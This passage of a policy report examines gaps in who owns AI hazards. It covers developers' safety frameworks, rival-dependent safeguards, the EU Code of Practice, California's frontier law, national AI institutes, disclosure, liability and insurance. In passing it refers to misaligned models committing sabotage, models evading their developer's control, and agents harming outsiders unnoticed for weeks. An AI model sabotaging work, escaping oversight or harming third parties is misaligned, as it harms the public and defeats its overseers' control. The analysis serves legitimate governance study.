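Developers know about these ownership gaps. Anthropic calls the overall level of catastrophic risk a collective action problem, and thinks the best solution would be for third parties to govern all the leading developers. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said that the industry should slow down. A coordinated slowdown has little precedent in the industry, and competition authorities might not allow one, according to The Business Times (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

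### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Since no one limits the total, developers have to decide what to do when a rival is careless. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and can then make the change only if:

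- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

When the framework came out, Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

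The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, strict filters on ChatGPT inconvenience honest users and may prevent few attacks. The conditions are also constraints, because a company that must announce weaker safeguards will probably hesitate to adopt them.

But the conditions protect less than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could go down to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A more careless rival also makes it easier to argue that weaker filters at OpenAI would add little risk.

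Small increases in risk can also add up. If a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster to 2%, and ten other developers then relax their safeguards one after another, each might add a tenth of a percentage point and honestly call that increase insignificant. Together they would raise the chance to 3%.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, like OpenAI's, allows comparisons with competitors, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, a lower standard at one company lowers the baseline for all. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which takes the opposing view that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company.

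Anthropic has dealt with the problem by dividing its policy into what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Hazard | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | A strong argument that users and thieves could not do much more harm with the model; Anthropic expects to meet this alone |
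| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour and on the company's monitoring | A strong argument that catastrophic sabotage will not happen; Anthropic expects to meet this alone |
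| AI that automates AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and publish risk reports with outside review | Protection even against governments and the company's own staff, and a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals |

For weapons that novices could make, Anthropic's commitment holds regardless of what its competitors do. As models become more dangerous, the commitment depends more on what they do.

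Anthropic commits in two situations to delaying a model that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A close race with one careless competitor fits neither situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

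Both commitments also depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic expects it will often lack. Such promises would be much more useful if an organisation gathered reliable information about every developer's safeguards, but no developer can do that for its competitors.

Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 without lowering any of its existing protections. Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei answered in October, includes the change in a list of criticisms of the company that thezvi reprints.

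Anthropic argues in its defence that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This may well be right, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. The change was also less abrupt than it looks, because the previous policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities first. The new policy at least requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such an argument, and requires Anthropic to admit when it considers the absolute risk significant.

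### Monitoring and learning from failure

A developer can monitor a hazard closely once it decides to. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI built a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin puts the extra computing cost at about 20%. Before that, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken weeks or months to notice what their agents had done to outsiders.

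Such monitoring finds what its designers thought of, and would not pick up a user who is slowly losing a skill. In the assessment, nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having a process to spot new kinds of risk after release. Ten scored that low on tracking changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Meta had the clearest process for adding a new kind of risk to its framework, but it applies only when a model can carry out a threatening scenario from start to finish, which leaves out harms that build up gradually.

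Someone also needs to receive the lessons from a failure. Only Microsoft clearly designated risk owners, assigning the role to specific types of senior executive. Seven companies scored 10% or less on this point. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk.

When a company changes a safety commitment, outsiders often can't tell whether it has learned something or just relaxed its rules. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August the wording was "we may notify", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. Anthropic published a long explanation when it gave up its promise to pause, so people can debate its reasons.

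### Which effects are real?

Missing promises are well documented, but it is much less certain that ownership gaps caused them or that they have led to more harm. The frameworks are also weak on hazards that do have owners. Leading developers accept responsibility for misaligned models, yet the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. The companies did better on protecting their models from theft, with a best score of 74%, probably because they could borrow established methods from cybersecurity. Being able to draw on a mature profession seems to help safety practice at least as much as having a named owner.

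A more speculative effect is that ownership gaps may create false reassurance. Suppose a model causes 100 units of expected harm, 60 from hazards on the developer's list and 40 from hazards not on it. If the developer cuts the listed harm by 90%, from 60 to 6, the total falls to 46. A customer who reads in the safety report that risk has fallen by 90%, and assumes this applies to all hazards, will believe the total is 10.

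The report in this example is accurate, and it will be more reassuring as work on the listed hazards improves. Developers do give some warning. Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, states that it does not cover every risk the company considers important. It is unclear whether a busy minister or a hospital buying software would notice this warning.

### The case for a short list

Developers have a good reason to concentrate on a few hazards. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A team of 60 specialists can put 20 people on each of three hazards or five on each of twelve, but a group of five may never get good at handling its hazard.

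Anthropic's work on biological weapons shows what a company can achieve by concentrating on one hazard. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for breaking its own filters that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared against nearly five months of outsiders' attempts. OpenAI's short list similarly led it to act in August, when it paused work on Astra and held back its largest planned training run of one kind.

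There is also some evidence that rules can become less specific when a framework covers more risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's third framework as an expansion of the risks it covered, but the revision also made several existing rules vaguer. The previous threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The revision also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one and removed the names of the councils responsible for decisions.

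Someone who favours a short list would predict this, though one revision cannot show that the longer list caused it. A comparison between companies mildly suggests the opposite. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest for their coverage of known risks, and both also scored above the 21% median for reducing risk, at 38% and 27% respectively. They are richer than most of the other companies, which may explain both results.

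The argument also assumes that every new hazard competes for the same people. A psychologist who studies dependence on chatbots would not otherwise be testing filters against nerve gas, so the constraint is often the budget, which a company can increase. Looking for hazards also takes far less work than managing them. A company could keep three hazards under strict rules and still pay two people to read the research and record which hazards it has decided to leave out and who, if anyone, is dealing with them. The case for a short list is a strong argument against twelve sets of strict rules, but it hardly justifies the nine scores of zero for failing to look for hazards.

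### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence would be a count of serious harms over several years, sorted by whether the hazard was on the developer's list at the time. The developers chose well if nearly all the harm came from listed hazards, but their lists are too short if a third of it came from elsewhere. The count would have to draw on surveys and long-term studies as well as incident reports, which alone would miss gradual harms and bias the result in favour of short lists.

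Someone could test whether covering more hazards reduces the work done on each by studying what happens inside a company when it adds one. OpenAI included manipulation in its governance framework in May 2026. Its staffing records and test results would show whether the biology and cybersecurity teams lost people or finished fewer tests before launches in the following year. Only OpenAI has those records, but an auditor with access to internal documents could check them.

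False reassurance would be the cheapest to test. Researchers could give half of a group of software buyers an ordinary safety report and the other half the same report with a front page listing the hazards that the developer did not assess. If both halves made the same decisions about where to use the model and with what precautions, either the buyers had already understood the report's limits or the extra page did not help. A few questions about what the buyers thought the developer had tested would show which explanation was right.

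## Can laws and institutions supply the missing owners?

Long before AI, governments faced hazards that no organisation owned, and they sometimes made a new or existing body responsible for one. Three of these attempts, in finance, planetary defence and emergency planning, have run long enough to have a track record.

### A council for financial crises

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each American financial regulator oversaw its own kind of firm or market, and nobody was responsible for the stability of the whole system. Some of the firms that made the crisis worse, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, did not face the kind of federal supervision that banks did. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to close the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Its ten voting members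 are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight regulators and an independent insurance expert.

The council has a wide mandate to identify and respond to threats to financial stability, but much narrower powers. It cannot impose a rule on any firm. It can recommend that a regulator act, or that Congress pass a law if no regulator has the authority. Its strongest power is to designate a firm other than a bank as systemically important, which puts the firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve.

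In 15 years the council has only once used its formal power to recommend new rules to a regulator. It did so in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then reformed money market funds. The SEC's chair had reportedly asked for the recommendation because most commissioners would not vote for the reform. The council has designated four firms, and all four had lost that designation by October 2018. None ever faced the stricter rules that designation was supposed to bring, because the Federal Reserve proposed the rules but never finished them. One of the four, the insurer MetLife, won a court case against the council. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, the council had failed, among other things, to assess how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress.

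In March 2026 the council proposed looking at risky activities before looking at firms, as the U.S. Treasury Department announced. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that the change would make it "all but impossible" to bring nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision.

The council has achieved a few things. Designation gave GE Capital, a lender, a reason to sell assets, and it sold $272 billion of them before it lost the designation. Eight payment and clearing systems have kept a separate designation since 2012 without much controversy, probably because they kept their existing regulators and the new requirements resembled the old ones. The council seems to do best when a hazard already has an owner that needs prompting to act. It also has a procedure for deciding which regulator is responsible for a product, which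 directly addresses the regulatory commons, but no regulator has ever used it.

### An office for asteroids

Since the 1990s, Congress and successive presidents have told NASA, the American space agency, to take the lead in protecting the Earth from asteroids and comets. In 2005 Congress set a target of finding 90% of the nearby objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by April 2025 NASA had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In June 2020 astronomers discovered one asteroid, between 50 and 200 metres across, only after it had passed inside the Moon's orbit.

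Money had been less of a problem than one might expect. The annual budget grew from $4 million to $40 million between 2009 and 2014, according to an earlier audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General. In 2016 NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office with broader duties, but in May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor. A new space telescope should finish the search, but funding constraints raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. It needs 10 to 12 years of observations, so NASA would reach the target around 2038 to 2040, about two decades late.

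Even so, NASA comes closest of the three to being a real owner. It can pay for a search without anyone's permission, and in September 2022 it showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit. No industry profits from asteroid impacts, so none lobbies against the work. The office mostly lacks staff and long-term plans.

### A lead department for every risk

The British government assigns each risk on its national list to a lead department, which prepares for it. The Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for pandemics. The *UK Covid 19 Inquiry Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that this model is "fundamentally unsuited" to emergencies that affect the whole of society.

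The health department could not prepare for a pandemic alone. It would have had to direct the Home Office to build health facilities at the border, and it would have needed the Treasury's agreement to support people's incomes. It had no authority over either department. The official responsible for pandemic preparedness told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. When Covid-19 arrived, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, took charge. The health department had owned a large part of the hazard only in name, and this was not obvious until the pandemic.

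The inquiry recommended abolishing the model for such emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them, because that office has the prime minister's authority. Ministers refused, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The inquiry's chair objected in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) that it was unclear what greater role the Cabinet Office would have.

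The government gave a fuller answer in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). The Cabinet Office now leads on each whole-system risk jointly with the department concerned, and has written plans for roughly when it would take over the response. The government argues that departments know their own sectors best. In a national power cut, for instance, the energy department would work with the grid operator while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else.

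That point is fair for emergency response but less convincing for preparation, because two leaders can each wait for the other to act. The inquiry cites a 2022 government review that found departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for unfamiliar crises, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

### A mandate is not the power to act

The table sets out what each of the three bodies can do by itself.

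| Body | Mandate | What it can do itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Threats to the US financial system | Designate firms and payment systems | Rules from the Federal Reserve, other regulators or Congress |
| NASA's planetary defence office | Asteroids and comets near the Earth | Pay for searches and plan missions | Staff and steady funding |
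| Department of Health and Social Care | Pandemics | Prepare the health service | Cooperation from the Home Office, the Treasury and other departments |

A legislature can easily write a mandate, but providing the power to act is harder because that power usually has to come from somebody who already has it. American insurers did not want the Federal Reserve to supervise them, and British departments did not want the Cabinet Office to take over their risks. NASA, by contrast, could start looking for asteroids without needing anyone else's power.

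This suggests that AI hazards differ in how easily a new body could own them. An office that ran long studies of whether people lose skills by using AI would resemble NASA's, since it would need money and volunteers but no authority over developers. An office responsible for failures that arise when agents from different companies interact would be in the British health department's position unless it could order companies to hand over records or change their products.

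### Four risks on a European list

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and campaigners, gives developers a way to show that they meet those duties. Developers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaches.

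Every developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four specified systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down;
- harmful manipulation, the deliberate distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six kinds of risk. Besides versions of the present four, it included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had reduced the compulsory list to the present four and moved discrimination to a set of other risks for developers to consider. Discrimination does not depend on the Code for an owner because it has its own laws, but removal from the list would matter more for a hazard without such a law.

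Beyond these four risks, a developer must also list other risks its model might create to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security. The developer then studies the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the relevant characteristics, which include a link to advanced capabilities, a significant impact, how fast harm spreads, whether one harm sets off others, and whether the harm can be reversed.

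Emotional dependence on chatbots could qualify under this procedure. Tens of millions of Europeans use the same few products, and a change to one model reaches all its users at once. Deskilling is a harder case because it is slow and only weakly linked to the most advanced capabilities, since an older model can also write a student's essay. The developer judges both risks first, and finding that a risk is not systemic leaves it with the least work. The Commission can dispute that finding, but it would have to look for a risk the company had left out.

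### Who is responsible inside the company?

The Code comes close to creating real ownership of systemic risk. It requires developers to allocate responsibility for that risk at every level of the organisation, and it sets out four roles, including "systemic risk ownership". The people in that role manage the risks and the response to serious incidents. People in the other three roles oversee them, support and monitor their work, and check that it is adequate. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

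OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section of four short paragraphs on this subject. OpenAI OpCo, an American company in the group, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the European Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For more detail, the framework refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework.

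The public can see which legal entity answers to which government, but not who at OpenAI owns the risk of manipulation. The framework is only a public summary of a longer document, which may well give names or job titles. None of the research leaders OpenAI listed in August 2026 was responsible for manipulation, so it may still be nobody's main job. The directors on the Irish board oversee the risks of models that engineers in California train, and they could easily end up in the position of the British health department. The section does not explain what happens if the Irish directors want to delay a model and the American executives do not.

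The treatment of manipulation raises a second problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the relevant part of the Code, which requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI put persuasion back into its documents in May 2026 without any tiers. Unless the longer document has some, OpenAI does not appear to meet this requirement for manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's argument that monitoring works better than testing might persuade a regulator to be patient, but the Code at least gives the regulator something specific to ask for, which no outsider had before.

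The framework also gives OpenAI some useful duties. OpenAI must reassess it at least once a year and present important changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish directors. It must then publish its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI dropped manipulation again, it would now have to explain why.

### The Californian threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take an enormous amount of computing to train, to publish a framework and follow it. According to the extract in METR, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it does not set those thresholds, so a developer can be penalised mainly for breaking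 its own rules.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk in three parts. The first two are much the same as in OpenAI's framework: the model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage or loss, in a single incident. The third is that the model must have caused the harm in one of a few ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
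- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The third part of the definition excludes more than the casualty threshold does. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to calculate drug doses, and an error kills 60 patients in one night. This single incident passes the threshold of more than 50, but the risk is not catastrophic under the Act because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. A nerve gas attack that killed 20 people and blinded 40 would count if the model had given expert-level help with it, but not if the attack had blinded 25, because the total would be 45.

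The table applies both sets of rules to the eight hazards scored earlier. "Developer decides" means the Code covers the hazard only if a developer identifies it as a systemic risk.

| Hazard | EU Code of Practice | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Compulsory | Covered above the threshold |
| Help with cyberattacks | Compulsory | Covered above the threshold if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
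| Misalignment | Compulsory, as loss of control | Covered above the threshold if the model evades control or commits a listed act |
| Mass persuasion | Compulsory, as harmful manipulation | Not covered |
| Discrimination in hiring | Developer decides | Not covered |
| Failures between different companies' agents | Developer decides | Covered only if an agent's conduct is on the list |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Developer decides | Not covered |
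| Loss of skills | Developer decides | Not covered |

The laws are firmest about the hazards that leading developers had already taken responsibility for. In one sense this is disappointing, since legislators mostly confirmed the industry's choices. But companies can't abandon a legal duty as easily as a voluntary commitment, at least not quietly. The laws probably make the most difference for manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped, and loss of control, which many companies had treated vaguely.

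California has also passed separate laws on other hazards, including companion chatbots, so legislators have not ignored everything outside one law's narrow definition. But a hazard outside that definition needs enough public attention to get a law of its own.

### Public bodies choose hazards too

Governments also set up AI institutes, which can study hazards that companies have no reason to study. The British and American institutes both changed their remits in 2025.

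In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asked it to work on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

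The two statements resemble developers' criteria for tracking a hazard, though the reasons differ. "Demonstrable" is stricter than "measurable" because it favours hazards that somebody has already shown to exist. An institute that investigates only demonstrable hazards will seldom discover new ones.

The British institute covers more than its new name suggests. Its May 2025 research agenda includes societal resilience and AI's influence on people, and it later surveyed how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support. It also helped run the persuasion study that compared AI with debate champions and canvassers. The American centre has kept closer to its brief, publishing evaluations of Chinese models, though in early 2026 it also started work on standards for AI agents. This work could eventually help with failures between companies, because a platform would need shared standards for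 identifying agents.

Both institutes test models by agreement with developers, but neither regulates anyone. Like other outside evaluators, they can therefore reduce uncertainty about a hazard without owning it, much as NASA could look for asteroids before it could deflect one.

A remit also depends on the government that grants it. In July 2026 Britain abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy and for the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) said that other departments would take over the department's functions. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office. More than seven weeks later, a small number of policy areas still had no department, according to MLex (2026). The Cabinet Office now leads overall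 AI strategy, while the business department handles AI growth, innovation and infrastructure.

This may be an advantage, because the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to be responsible for whole-system risks. But a split between strategy and growth could also leave a hazard such as deskilling with neither department. Officials in charge of growth have no obvious reason to study it, and those in charge of strategy have little contact with the schools and employers who could do something about it.

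### The Security Council's mandate

The same thing happens between states. In 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss the existential risks of AI. Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, criticised the meeting in the IPS Journal. The Council's mandate is peace and security, so the meeting left out AI's social, economic and labour effects. Ramos thinks these effects, including the erosion of people's cognitive and emotional skills, can be as serious as losing control of AI agents.

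Many members said that the Security Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. Ramos replies that no one is in charge when everyone is. This is the regulatory commons on a world scale, but the members' objection was reasonable. The Council can impose binding obligations on states, which is why the members want to keep its remit narrow. The UN's labour and education agencies have a better claim to the subjects the Council left out, but they have much less power to compel governments to act.

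Ramos would first define the job and then design an institution to do it, as governments did when they set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency for frontier AI, with compulsory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations. Ramos wants to add compulsory risk registries and an emergency mechanism, and wants the evaluations to cover AI's effects on people.

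She also identifies an obstacle that her plan does not remove. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, works because its members are officials who do roughly the same job in each country. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. An international body made up of their officials would lack those powers too. Her example of the OECD's deal on a minimum corporate tax, which unravelled after the United States withdrew, shows how fragile agreements can be.

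### Disclosure

Some remedies do not require anyone to appoint an owner. The simplest is to make all companies report on the same list of hazards.

Greenhouse gas reporting is the main precedent. Saeri and colleagues cite research by Downar and colleagues, which found that after Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, even though the reporting rule did not require cuts.

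Companies' public reporting on AI risks has large gaps. By early 2026, 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies had not publicly acknowledged a single AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues found that 62% of the largest thousand had not. Among those that develop general-purpose models, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies that surveyed experts considered most responsible for a risk because of their role were no more likely than others to mention it. EU law requires notices to users and technical documents for regulators, but not a public account of the AI risks a company faces or creates.

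The emissions result may not carry over to AI hazards. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so an investor can compare two companies and a manager can see whether the total has fallen. Emotional dependence has no equivalent unit, so a company could write about it thoughtfully every year without changing what it does. Saeri and colleagues try to address this by asking companies to match each risk to the measures they take against it, and by varying the list with a company's sector and role.

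Disclosure might still help with ownership, even if it reduces no risk directly. If every company had to state which hazards on the same list it considers its own, a regulator could see which ones nobody had claimed.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a hazard an owner after it causes harm, in the hope that companies will take precautions to avoid being held liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains negligence using a 1932 American case in which a federal court set out the basic idea. A tugboat owner lost cargo in a storm that a radio would have warned him about. Most tugs had no working radio, but the court still found him at fault, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Following common practice is therefore not a complete defence.

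Applied to AI, this reasoning could cover hazards that the whole industry neglects. If a $2 million test would have removed a 5% chance of $100 million in harm, it would have prevented an average of $5 million in harm, and a developer that skipped it would struggle to defend itself by pointing out that its rivals skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues add that a court might use a voluntary standard, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what a reasonable company does, which would give the standard legal weight without any new law.

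Courts can use this reasoning only if somebody sues. Suppose the same $5 million of harm falls on 100,000 people at $50 each. Few of them would notice it, and none would hire a lawyer. Group lawsuits help when the victims can prove that the same act harmed them all, but that is hard to prove for a gradual loss of skill. The EU planned a law to make claims over AI easier because proof is so difficult, but it abandoned the plan in early 2025.

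At the other extreme, some harms are too large for any company to pay for. American law has dealt with this for nuclear power since 1957 by capping operators' liability, so that victims can count on quick compensation up to the cap. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the harm a reactor can do. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has less reason to spend money on making one less likely, because it will not pay for damage beyond what it can afford.

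Insurance can supply some of the missing incentive. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless customers more and may refuse to cover them, so it does part of an owner's job without needing a mandate. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look beyond mere compliance.

But insurers need accidents to be mostly independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers that use AI, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and very rarely more than 130, so premiums of $13,000 each will nearly always cover them. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and a fault in it would affect either all of them or none. The average loss is the same, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10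 billion of claims in the other. That year's $130 million of premiums would cover about 1% of them.

This may be one reason some insurers are backing away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Insurance will probably work best for frequent, moderate and unconnected accidents, such as a booking agent's mistakes. Insurers will soon have enough data to price these, and could easily require a spending limit or an approval step.

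### The case against naming owners

There are also reasons to doubt that more hazards should have named owners. The political scientist Christopher Hood argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that officials and organisations work hard to avoid blame, including through how they divide responsibilities. An organisation that expects to be blamed for a hazard may define it narrowly, delegate it to a contractor or avoid collecting evidence that it exists. Heavy penalties could also discourage developers from searching their old records for incidents.

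An owner can also produce paperwork in place of safety. Kierans and colleagues describe research showing that, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, officials in Japanese nuclear regulation strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. British pandemic planning had a similar weakness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the system had concentrated on creating groups, sub-groups and documents. Public Health England alone had separate teams for training, exercises, modelling and several other subjects, but together they did not amount to a permanent capacity to respond to a health emergency on a large scale.

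Both objections concern how to hold an owner to account more than whether to have one. Australia plans to protect companies that report promptly, which is meant to reduce the fear of blame. A duty to achieve a result that outsiders can check, such as NASA's 90% target, is harder to satisfy with documents. NASA missed that target, but the size of the shortfall is public.

A deeper objection is that society should put less effort into controlling each hazard at its source and more into preparing to withstand whatever happens. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those improvements.

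Resilience has a clear advantage against unowned hazards because it does not depend on knowing who caused the harm. A bank that delays large transfers to new accounts protects its customers from fraudsters who use AI-generated voices, whichever company made the model. A school that sets some handwritten exams will notice if its pupils can no longer write, whether or not any developer has accepted responsibility. These measures also help against hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

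Resilience works less well against the most extreme hazards. No society could comfortably absorb a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, so strict controls at the source still make sense for those hazards. Resilience also has ownership problems. The British lead-department model, which was meant to prepare the country for emergencies, is one example. Someone has to pay for the bank's checks and the school's exams, but much of the benefit goes to other people.

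If one of the ten hospitals kept 200 spare boxes of the drug, it could lose 20 boxes a week for ten weeks without running short. That might be long enough for someone to notice that the shortage was not real. But to build that reserve, the hospital would have to order more from the wholesaler than it uses. If several hospitals did so at once, they would cause the shortage they were preparing for, so someone would have to arrange extra supplies and decide which hospital stocks up first.
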